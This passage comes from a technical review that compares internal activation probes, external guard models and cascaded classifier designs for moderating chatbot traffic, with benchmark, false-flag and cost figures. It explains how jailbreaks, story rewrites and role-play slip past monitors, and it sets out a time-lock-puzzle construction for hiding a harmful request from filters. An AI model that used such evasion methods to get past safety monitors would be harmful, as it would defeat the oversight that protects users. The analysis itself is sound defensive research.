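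| Llama Guard 3 (external, 8 billion) | 0.560 | 0.455 |

RoBERTa, a small text model from 2019 with no access to activations, closed about two-thirds of the gap between ShieldGemma and Kelp on the first dataset and about four-fifths on the second. RoBERTa can't classify harm without training, so the researchers presumably trained it on the same kind of answers as Kelp. If so, most of Kelp's lead over the large guard models came from training on the protected model's own answers, which an operator can also do for an external classifier. The remaining five to seven points are a better estimate of what the activations and Kelp's design contributed.

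Li and colleagues also tested three earlier internal classifiers on the same answers, and all three scored below RoBERTa on both text datasets, so access to activations was not enough by itself. Unlike those classifiers, Kelp carries a memory from token to token, and its training method discourages its score from falling once it has risen. When a wrapper replaced every answer Kelp flagged with a fixed refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 16.5% to 2.0%, while a standard measure of general helpfulness dropped only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

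Ant Group ran a similar test, and the result depended on the protected model. It let its two Ling models answer freely and compared SingProbe with two guard models and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model used as a judge. On the smaller Ling model, SingProbe had the lowest average F1 of the four, 0.473 against 0.518 to 0.585 for the others. On the larger one it had the highest, 0.645 against 0.596 for the runner-up, although two of the external classifiers still beat it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

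These figures are rough. Nobody had labelled the new answers, so Ant Group scored each classifier against the majority vote of the other three. This method would lower SingProbe's score for catching a harmful answer that the three text-based classifiers all missed, and would raise the score of a classifier that shared the others' mistakes. Harmful answers were also rare, so a few disagreements could change F1 considerably.

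SingProbe's result on prompts has a different weakness. Ant Group let the protected model write up to 512 tokens of its answer and averaged the prompt scores over those tokens. By then a streaming service would already have shown the user several paragraphs. The averaging may also make the task easier, since the start of a refusal strongly suggests that the prompt was harmful. PGuard's prompt score is available before the answer begins, so its near tie with the guard models is better evidence that an internal classifier can take over the prompt check.

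When an average covers only a few benchmarks, one of them can also determine which model ranks higher. In Alibaba's test on answers, the guard model WildGuard-7B scored 0.429 on S-Eval and PGuard scored 0.881. Without S-Eval, WildGuard-7B's average rises from 0.816 to 0.871 and PGuard's falls from 0.860 to 0.857, which puts WildGuard-7B ahead.

The main reason to doubt these results is that developers tested their own classifiers. On answers to prompts from the XSTest benchmark, the WildGuard guard model scored 0.593 in the *SingProbe Technical Report* and 0.912 in *PGuard*. The two teams may have used different answers or settings. The difference between these scores is more than ten times as large as any gap in the first table, so the papers don't establish whether internal classifiers are more or less accurate than guard models. They make it plausible that a well-trained internal classifier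 is roughly as accurate as an open guard model of about eight billion parameters, while using a small fraction of the compute.

### False flags on ordinary traffic

An internal classifier that replaces the external ones must also avoid flagging harmless conversations. Ant Group tested this on mathematics problems, programming tasks, science questions and general instructions. On Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe flagged 0.08% of the prompts and 0.01% of the answers. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 0.16% and 0.27% in its strict mode, which gave it the best F1 of any guard model on answers. In a looser mode it flagged 0.02% of the prompts and 0.06% of the answers, but its F1 was lower. SingProbe did well, but arithmetic and school science are easy to recognize as harmless, and most of the classifiers flagged nothing in the mathematics problems.

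Alibaba ran PGuard on WildChat, a set of real ChatGPT conversations, and on Alpaca, a set of simple instructions. WildChat produced far more flags. The table shows the results for the recurrent version of PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B and for three guard models.

| Classifier | WildChat prompts flagged | WildChat answers flagged | Alpaca prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard | 7.0% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 10.0% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
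| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.3% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 5.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

*PGuard* treats WildChat as benign, but WildChat's users sometimes asked for harmful things, so some of these flags are probably right. PGuard's categories of harm also include insults and unqualified medical advice. Even so, a wrapper that refused every flagged prompt would turn away one WildChat user in fourteen. Anthropic's classifiers, which cover a much narrower range of harm, each refuse 0.1% of the same logs.

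PGuard's F1 scores come from the same thresholds that produced these flags. An operator who wanted to refuse conversations based on PGuard alone would have to raise the thresholds considerably, and would then miss more harm than the benchmark scores suggest. The guard models have the same problem, so this isn't a reason to keep them as they are. But matching their F1 scores doesn't show that a single internal classifier can run a wrapper. Alibaba also tested PGuard with an external guard model that reviews what PGuard flags.

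### A theoretical limit on external filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an external classifier could not be made good enough even in principle, a question that benchmarks can't settle. They prove that, for some language models, no efficient filter without access to the model's internals can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

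The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. To make one, a sender multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

that is, the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Cryptographers believe that extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With the toy values p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings. The shortcut reduces 1,024 to 4 modulo 60, and 2⁴ gives the solution, 16.

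An attacker can encrypt a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. The attacker then generates an innocent-looking prompt with a simple language model, using those bits wherever the model would normally choose randomly between possible next tokens. Someone with the same simple model can recover the bits from the prompt. In the proof, the protected model recovers them, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the protected model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from any other.

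The result depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The filter must be much faster than the model and must work without access to the model's architecture and weights. Harmless prompts must be varied enough to hide the bits. Most importantly, someone must have built the protected model to decode such prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

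The theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model it protects. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trustworthy model of that strength could use it in place of the untrusted one. This objection is somewhat persuasive when the protected model might be working against its operator, but less so for an ordinary chatbot, because a classifier trained only to judge conversations can't answer users' questions.

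A separate theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues construct a model and a measure of harm that the filter can't consult, such that no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones. They note that if harm is easy to recognize, an output filter is easy to build. Plain instructions for making a toxic gas are usually easy to recognize as harmful. The theorem is more relevant to their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

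Both theorems concern filters without access to the model's internals, so neither shows that a probe would succeed where an external filter fails. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the protected model eventually processes the decrypted request, so its internal computation must contain the request at some point. A probe that read the model's internal states before the model had solved the puzzle would have no more information than an external filter. One that read them afterwards would still have to recognize the request with a tiny fraction of the model's computing power, after training on examples that contained no puzzles. PGuard has a practical version of this problem. Alibaba acknowledges that it can miss an attack that leaves too little trace in the layers it uses, and gives deep role-play and fictional framing as possible examples.

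## The case for keeping separate classifiers

Many operators can't use an internal classifier because they have no access to activations. A shop that builds its customer-service chatbot on another company's model sends text through an API and gets text back. It can still run an external classifier on each message and answer. The same classifier can cover chatbots built on several models, and it keeps working when a supplier replaces one of them. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, objects to probes on these grounds. An outside auditor who checks a company's chat logs also has only the text to work with.

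A separate model also provides a second judgment that doesn't depend on how the protected model processed the text. The same fictional framing can mislead both models, but the external classifier may have been trained on that trick even if the protected model was not.

### Probabilities instead of activations

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step along with the text. If an answer begins with "Sure" when "Sorry" was almost as likely, the text alone doesn't show how close the model came to refusing. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that uses these probabilities and needs no activations.

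ProbGuard takes the 50 most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and combines the tokens into a single vector:

z_i = Σ_j p_(i,j) e_(i,j)

Here p_(i,j) is the rescaled probability of candidate j at step i, and e_(i,j) is the vector that ProbGuard's own model uses for that piece of text. Models split text into tokens differently, so ProbGuard converts each candidate back into text and splits it again with its own tokenizer. This lets one classifier work with several protected models. A network built from Qwen3-8B then takes the prompt and the vectors and estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful. To train it, Huang and colleagues continued each partial answer 16 times and used the share of harmful continuations as the target.

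In a test on Qwen3-8B with six kinds of jailbreak, ProbGuard used only the first ten tokens of each answer. It reduced the average share of successful attacks from 53.8% to 0.8% on one set of harmful requests and from 37.8% to 0.7% on another. With the same ten tokens, Llama Guard 3 reduced it to 3.7% and 1.2%. The results don't include a false-positive rate, so they don't show how many harmless answers ProbGuard would stop.

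Most of ProbGuard's accuracy seems to come from its training target rather than from the token probabilities. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted and measured risk, so lower is better. On one dataset, with Qwen3-8B as the protected model, ProbGuard scored 0.014, compared with 0.016 for a version that used only the chosen tokens and 0.115 for the best existing method. An operator whose API returns only text could therefore train a similar classifier and lose little accuracy. A version that used Qwen3-8B's activations scored 0.089 and didn't work with the other two protected models at all.

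### Screening prompts before the model runs

An external filter can block a prompt before the protected model starts processing it. An internal classifier can only act after the model has processed the prompt, which takes roughly 45 to 90 milliseconds according to Chen. For a company that runs its own model, blocking early saves little, because nearly all prompts are harmless and the model has to process them anyway. Early blocking matters more to an operator who uses another company's API, because a blocked prompt never leaves the operator's servers.

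Chen designed COGNIT-Guard for this position. A first classifier based on word statistics runs on an ordinary processor. If it is less than 70% confident, it passes the prompt to a second model, which has 322 million parameters and runs on a Huawei accelerator chip. Chen trained the system on Chinese questions about law and compliance, where harmless questions often contain alarming words. On 607 new prompts, the second model alone missed six of 369 violations and flagged one of 238 harmless questions, down from 85 before this training.

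The model took about 22 milliseconds per prompt. In a live test on 130 prompts, the two-step version took 42 milliseconds on average because the word-statistics step alone took 39. But only seven prompts needed the accelerator chip, so the chip could serve many more users.

COGNIT-Guard did much worse outside its specialty. The best version correctly classified 65% of 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese. A filter that let everything through would have scored 67%, because 1,406 of the questions were safe. Chen's counts imply that the best version caught about a third of the unsafe questions and flagged a fifth of the safe ones. A small filter like this can protect a legal-advice service, but a general chatbot would need a broader one.

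### Classifiers that take a written rule

Operators also differ in what they want to block. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a fixed list of harm categories. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested the eight-billion-parameter version on cases involving privacy law, financial regulation and platform rules. The model ranked violations above compliant cases quite well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but at its normal threshold it flagged only about 8% of the violations.

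The usual remedy is to train a new classifier on thousands of examples labelled under the operator's policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common, and it needs retraining whenever the policy changes. In policy-conditioned moderation, the operator instead supplies the written rule along with the text to judge. A gaming forum that decides to allow discussion of cheats in single-player games can edit one sentence and apply the new rule to the next post.

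OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open models, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning step by step, and gives a verdict. If the reasoning shows that the model misunderstood a sentence in the policy, a moderator can rewrite that sentence. A probe gives only a score, or at best a score for each category. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, to change its policies after a launch faster than it could retrain a classifier. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total compute.

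OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests the models on several policies at once and counts a result as correct only if the model is right about every policy.

| Model | Right on all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

The measure is strict. If a model judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. In OpenAI's comparison, the smaller safeguard model did about as well as GPT-5, which shows that training a model to apply policies helps a great deal.

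OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform handles. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy it was given. The reasoning is therefore useful evidence about a verdict, but not a reliable record of how the model reached it.

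### Testing whether classifiers apply the rule

Supplying a rule doesn't ensure that a classifier will use it. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for text and images, warns that classifiers often learn a shortcut from surface patterns to fixed labels. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that image classifiers often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow the policy when it changes. Sadhu and colleagues tested both internal and external text classifiers for the same failure.

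They built a very simple probe for the purpose, the Internal Compliance Score. It needs no gradual training, only the average activations for compliant and violating examples:

d = (mean of compliant − mean of violating) / length of that difference

score = h · d

The probe reads h, the activation vector at the last token of a case, and a high score indicates compliance. Each case consisted of a rule and a scenario, and the researchers removed the official outcome from the text. With the correct rule, the probe had an AUROC of 0.952. The researchers then refitted it with the rule deleted, with the rules shuffled within each field of regulation, and with a rule from a different field. The AUROC was 0.955 each time. With the rule but no scenario, it fell to 0.563.

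This result may reflect the test cases more than the probe. A story about a company that kept customer data for 400 days sounds like a violation under almost any rule, so the scenario alone can be enough to predict the label. A classifier that only counted words also did better without the rule (AUROC 0.931) than with it (0.896). To rule out such shortcuts, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of four cases, pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one set, the rules limit when a bank may use simplified checks on dormant accounts.

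| Rule | Retail account holding $2,500 | Institutional account holding $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears in one violation and one compliant case. A detector has to identify the account type, find the rule's limit for that type, and compare the balance with that limit. The next table shows the results on these sets.

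| Detector | AUROC | All four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Internal Compliance Score, not refitted | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe fitted to these cases (on Qwen3-8B) | 0.670 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, without the rule | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG-4B, with the rule | 0.535 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74% |

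Random guessing would get all four cases right 6.25% of the time. A detector that ignores the rule never does, because it gives each scenario the same verdict under both rules and so gets exactly two of the four right. The low scores for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are unsurprising, since neither received the rule. LPG-4B's result is more damaging, because its developers designed it to apply custom rules.

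Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, trained the guard model LPG-4B to reason in ten internal vectors instead of text, then output a verdict and the number of any rule broken. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 violations, each with the relevant rule and four irrelevant ones, and it flagged 182. When they removed the relevant rule, LPG-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of those 182 cases. When they instead replaced the rule with one that permitted the same behaviour, the verdict changed to "safe" in only 7.1%. LPG-4B apparently responds more to the presence of a rule on the right topic than to what the rule permits. It still gave the correct rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time, so a person checking its citations would usually find the right rule even though the verdict hardly depended on what that rule said.

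There is less evidence for the success of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers tested it on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of sets with all four cases right is 59% to 85%. Reasoning also used more computation than an immediate verdict. The researchers conclude that the cases are solvable, but not that reasoning is necessary or sufficient to solve them. They didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, which might do better than the general model they used because OpenAI trained it specifically to reason about policies.

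Other tests suggest that a fast classifier can follow some rule changes, but not consistently. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model that checks the actions of AI agents without writing out any reasoning. Hu and colleagues edited rules so that the correct verdict changed for 30 actions and stayed the same for 30 others. One of the model's two outputs was right on 21 of the changed cases and all the unchanged ones. The other was right on all the changed cases but only 24 of the unchanged ones. When they cut the time limit for keeping data from 90 days to 30, the first output still accepted all six actions that now broke the rule. The second rejected those six, but also rejected six actions that kept data for only 14 days.

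Developers are also trying to train guards directly to follow custom rules. The SingGuard team creates training examples by relabeling the same content under different rules. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses similar examples to train guards for AI agents, and its four-billion-parameter version reaches 71.8% accuracy on DynaBench, a benchmark of custom policies. However, DynaBench is a poor test of rule-following. Sadhu and colleagues found that a word-count classifier with no access to the policies could reach an AUROC of 0.982 when trained and tested on different parts of DynaBench's test set.

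### The cost of reasoning

For now, external classifiers that reason before giving a verdict have the clearest advantage in applying written rules. Being separate from the protected model isn't enough, as LPG-4B's results show. Li, Zhao and Xiao measured the benefits and drawbacks of reasoning by taking cases that a classifier should flag and removing only the broken rule, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general model, correctly switched to "safe" in 64% of cases without written reasoning and in 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained for custom rules, did so in only 36%.

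On average, reasoning increased the time per case from about a quarter of a second to 8.4 seconds. Most users would lose patience if an operator waited that long before showing an answer, and an operator who ran the check afterwards could only withdraw an answer the user had already seen. LPG-4B took about three-quarters of a second and was more accurate than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on Li, Zhao and Xiao's benchmarks, which resembled LPG-4B's training data. But it failed on the crossed cases, which suggests that its ten internal vectors can't yet replace written reasoning.

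### What operators of their own models can reply

A company that runs its own model has access to the activations and can quickly refit a probe after an upgrade. Sadhu and colleagues refitted the Internal Compliance Score on nine models and fine-tuned variants, using ten pairs of labelled examples for each field of regulation. The score's AUROC stayed between 0.948 and 0.962, and each refit took seconds when the activations were already stored. They also needed labelled examples to choose the layer and the threshold.

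A probe with a good AUROC after refitting may still not be ready for use. A threshold that gave 5% false positives in one field of regulation gave 26% or more in the worst cases elsewhere. The probe also flagged 18% of a set of ordinary instructions, while Qwen3Guard flagged 0.1%. Operators would have to use more data and do more testing than the ten pairs suggest, as Google and Anthropic did for their much better probes.

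Unfamiliar data is a harder problem. Sadhu and colleagues combined eleven datasets on regulation and general safety, fitted the probe on ten and tested it on the eleventh, and repeated this for each dataset. The average AUROC was 0.728, the same as for a classifier that only counted words. Results varied widely between datasets. On the regulatory cases described above, the probe scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and word counts 0.865. The main model had one billion parameters, and moving to one with eight billion raised the probe's average only to 0.758. Activations evidently contain information that word counts miss, but a simple probe doesn't reliably use it on new kinds of data.

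Probes might still narrow the gap in applying rules when the protected model is larger. On the crossed cases, probes fitted to the one-billion-parameter model stayed at chance, while the best probe on an eight-billion-parameter model reached 0.670. The models behind commercial chatbots are much larger, and many reason before they answer. Activations recorded after a model has reasoned about the rule might already contain the result of the comparison, but Sadhu and colleagues didn't test a probe on them. If the chatbot would do that reasoning anyway, the probe would add almost no computation.

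Operators whose rules change often have more need of a classifier that follows written rules. A developer with a few stable rules, such as a ban on help with biological weapons, can label many examples once and refit a probe after each model upgrade. With probes, a platform whose business customers each write their own rules would need labelled examples and a threshold for every customer, and would have to revise them whenever a customer edited its rules. Such a platform has a much stronger reason to pay for a separate reasoning model.

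## The case for using both together

An operator can score every exchange with a probe, which takes little compute, and get a second judgment on only a few of them from an external classifier, which takes much more. Two imperfect classifiers can also be more accurate together than the better one is alone, provided they make different mistakes.

### Why different mistakes help

Suppose two classifiers each flag 95% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. The operator can flag an exchange when either classifier flags it, or only when both do. The table applies these rules to the earlier example of one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful.

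| Rule | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Either one flags | almost 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Both flag | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Requiring both classifiers to flag an exchange misses five more harmful exchanges but removes 99% of the false flags. If the classifiers made identical mistakes, all three rows would be the same.

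The operator can also average the two scores, so that a confident score outweighs a hesitant one. How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the classifiers' random errors. If each classifier's scores have a standard deviation of s around their typical value, the average has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging leaves the spread unchanged at ρ = 1 and reduces it by 29% at ρ = 0. The next table shows the effect for two idealised classifiers. Their scores follow bell curves, harmful exchanges score on average three standard deviations higher than harmless ones, and the threshold allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

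| Correlation between errors | Detection rate of the averaged score |
|---|---|
| 1 (no better than one classifier) | 46% |
| 0.8 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0 | 88% |

Real scores are messier, but the pattern explains why an operator might add a classifier that is no more accurate than the existing one.

At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a set of roughly 7,000 jailbreak exchanges to compare a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, one made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of its size. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe alone let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the Haiku one. Averaging the probe's raw score with the Haiku classifier's worked best, far better than either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers' scores helped only modestly, although that pair cost more to run.

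To find out why, the researchers ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The probe's ranking agreed with Haiku's less than the smaller external classifier's did. Inaccuracy is an unlikely explanation for this, because the probe was more accurate than the smaller external classifier.

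The probe and the external classifiers were trained on the same conversations, which suggests that the activations added new information. But the probe also used Sonnet 4, a larger model than either external classifier. The three pairs that Anthropic tested are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because none combined Haiku with an external classifier as large as Sonnet.

The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they tested on, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. This probably matters little for the probe and Haiku, since equal weights were close to the best. The idealised example would also suggest equal weights for two classifiers of similar accuracy.

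In Google's tests on cyberattack prompts, a probe and a prompted classifier missed different attacks. Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to a set of attacks. Their selected probe missed 2.4% of the jailbroken prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier, missed 8.7%. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. So at least 6% of the jailbreaks got past Flash but not the probe, and at least 21% of the stories got past the probe but not Flash.

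### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic's production design for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses both a cascade and an average. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes a first threshold, the wrapper sends the exchange to an external classifier made from Haiku 4.5, which judges the answer together with the prompt. The wrapper then combines the two raw scores:

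final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × external score

If the probe gives an exchange a raw score of 2, equivalent to an 88% probability of harm, and the external classifier gives it −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. Anthropic doesn't publish the threshold for refusing, but if it were 0, this score would fall below it and the user would receive the answer despite the probe's high score.

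If the probe's score were 4 instead, the final score would be 0.85 and the wrapper would refuse, even though the external classifier rated the exchange harmless. With a threshold of 0, preventing a refusal requires an external score at least 1.22 times as far below zero as the probe's score is above it. The external classifier can therefore correct a moderately confident probe more easily than a very confident one.

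An ordinary cascade discards the probe's score once the external classifier has run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used that simpler design in their earlier tests and suggested including the probe's score in the final decision. Keeping the score requires no extra computation because the wrapper already has it.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real conversations without affecting what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have turned away about one exchange in 18.

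Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the research paper gives it as the share of all traffic flagged. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged is at most 0.05%. The shadow test doesn't measure how much harm the system missed. Anthropic relied for that on paid testers, who found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in this system than in the three others in the table below.

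| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier for everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Smaller external classifier, then Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku 4.5 together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest benefit of the probe is that it saves compute. The production system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two external classifiers, but it flagged slightly more traffic. Anthropic also compares the production system's 0.05% rate with the 0.38% rise in refusals from its original Constitutional Classifiers. Most of that improvement came before the probe, since Anthropic's later version of the same two-classifier design refused only 0.073%. The systems guarded different Claude models at different times, so small differences between these rates mean little.

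### Where the savings come from

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of a cascade:

total cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute needed to run the first and second classifiers on an exchange, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first passes to the second. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total much.

In Anthropic's cascade of two external classifiers, the smaller one used about a third as much compute as Haiku and escalated around 10% of traffic to it. If running Haiku on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of this because it runs on every exchange. A probe takes almost no compute, so replacing the smaller classifier with a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the average to about 0.055 units, which is the eightfold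 saving in the table.

An operator who can't access activations could still build a cascade from two external classifiers, as Chen did with word statistics and a small language model. The first stage would take much more compute than a probe, but much less than running the larger classifier on everything.

A cascade also delays fewer users, because only escalated exchanges have to wait for the external classifier. But the operator has to maintain two classifiers. Refitting the probe may shift the range of its scores, so the operator also has to check the first threshold and the weights in the average each time.

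In a laboratory test on the jailbreak exchanges, Anthropic's combination of the probe and Haiku stopped more attacks than Haiku alone and cost about a hundredth as much to run. Nearly all of that cost came from Haiku, the external classifier, so Haiku must have run on only about 1% of the exchanges. Sending 5.5% of exchanges to Haiku in production saves less but gives it more chances to correct the probe.

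### Google's cascade

In Google's design, the probe decides clear cases in both directions. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt passes.
- If it is at or above τ₂, the wrapper flags the prompt.
- If it is between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

Flash follows written instructions and returns a verdict without a score, so the wrapper has nothing to average.

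Anthropic's external classifier can prevent a refusal even when the probe's score is high, but in Google's design a high enough score leads to a flag without any review. Google's design makes the probe's high-scoring false positives harder to correct, but it also prevents Flash from clearing attacks that the probe scored that highly, which is useful given how many jailbreaks Flash missed.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers imagine Flash classifying every prompt, then move prompts back to the probe, starting with the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they take prompts from whichever end adds the least error per Flash call saved. The total error can fall at first, because the probe gets some clear cases right that Flash gets wrong. It rises again as the probe is given prompts that Flash classifies more accurately. The best thresholds are those where the total error is lowest.

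An operator with a fixed budget could sometimes do better by switching randomly between two pairs of thresholds, but an attacker could then resubmit a prompt until the chosen pair let it through. Kramár and colleagues show that the setting with the lowest error never needs this randomness.

On the researchers' weighted error measure, which counts false flags on ordinary traffic most heavily, the selected probe scored 2.64% and Flash scored 2.04%. The best cascade had a lower error than Flash and cost about a fiftieth as much. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, for the uncertain prompts gave worse results at every cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

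The paper mostly reports that 8% of prompts go to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. If those prompts cost as much on average as the rest, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending everything. The quoted cost of one-fiftieth fits the lower figure better, unless the deferred prompts were much shorter than the rest.

The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings. The probe's interval shows how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and again picked the best, while Flash's reflects the limited number of test prompts. The researchers also drew the curve of cost against error by trying different thresholds on the test data, so its lowest point probably looks a little too good. The results are good evidence that a cascade can come close to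 Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost, but weak evidence that it is more accurate.

### PGuard with a reasoning reviewer

Alibaba tried a stricter arrangement, in which the external classifier can clear what the probe flags but can't flag anything else. In this test, *PGuard* combines its internal classifier on Qwen3.5-Flash with YuFeng-XGuard, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Alibaba used jailbreak prompts from S-Eval and had Qwen3.5-Flash write new answers. The table combines the results for prompts and answers, and its last column is calculated from the published percentages.

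| System | F1 | Precision | Recall | Implied false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 92.91 | 90.77 | 95.16 | 6 |
| PGuard alone | 95.16 | 95.16 | 95.16 | 3 |
| PGuard, then YuFeng-XGuard | 96.72 | 98.33 | 95.16 | 1 |

All of the cascade's gain over PGuard came from precision. The percentages fit a test with 62 harmful items, of which each system caught 59. The improvement from 95.16 to 96.72 therefore seems to come from two fewer false flags, which could easily be chance.

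The counts also suggest that the two classifiers missed the same three harmful items. The cascade flags an item only if both classifiers flag it, yet it caught 59 harmful items, as many as either one alone, so both must have caught the same 59. In this small test, adding YuFeng-XGuard helped with harmless items but couldn't have caught any of the harmful items the first classifier missed, even if it had reviewed every item.

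A larger test on Alpaca's simple instructions gives better evidence about false flags. PGuard alone flagged 0.215% of the answers, YuFeng-XGuard alone flagged 0.144%, and the cascade blocked 0.056%, or 16 answers. In the cascade, YuFeng-XGuard reviewed only about one answer in 465 and cleared roughly three-quarters of the answers it reviewed.

This reduction is useful, but much smaller than independent mistakes would produce. If the two classifiers' flags had been unrelated, both would have flagged about 0.0003% of the answers, which is less than one answer in this test. Some of the 16 may have deserved a flag, and the rest were probably harmless answers that are hard for both classifiers to judge correctly. An operator who multiplied the two false-positive rates would badly underestimate how many false flags remain.

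### Harm that never reaches the second classifier

In all three designs, the external classifier never examines an exchange that the probe scores low enough. This limits the recall of the whole system:

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first classifier sends to the second, and r₂ is the share of those that the second then flags. If each is 95%, the system catches about 90% of harmful exchanges. Even a perfect second classifier could raise this only to 95%. In Google's design, r₁ also includes attacks that the probe flags directly, but attacks that score below τ₁ still pass. Anthropic's averaging has the same limit, because the wrapper calculates the average only for exchanges the probe has escalated.

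The operator can raise r₁ by lowering the first threshold, which sends more exchanges for review. If a probe uses 0.1% of the protected model's compute and a large external classifier uses 25%, escalating 5% of exchanges would add 1.35% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. Escalating 20% would add 5.1%, about a fifth of what running the external classifier on every exchange would add.

Despite this limit, a cascade can beat its stronger classifier on a fixed test. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. A probe with a low threshold sends it 99% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the cascade catches about 940 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones. The operator can then lower the stronger classifier's threshold to recover some of the lost detections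 and still have fewer false flags than the classifier had alone.

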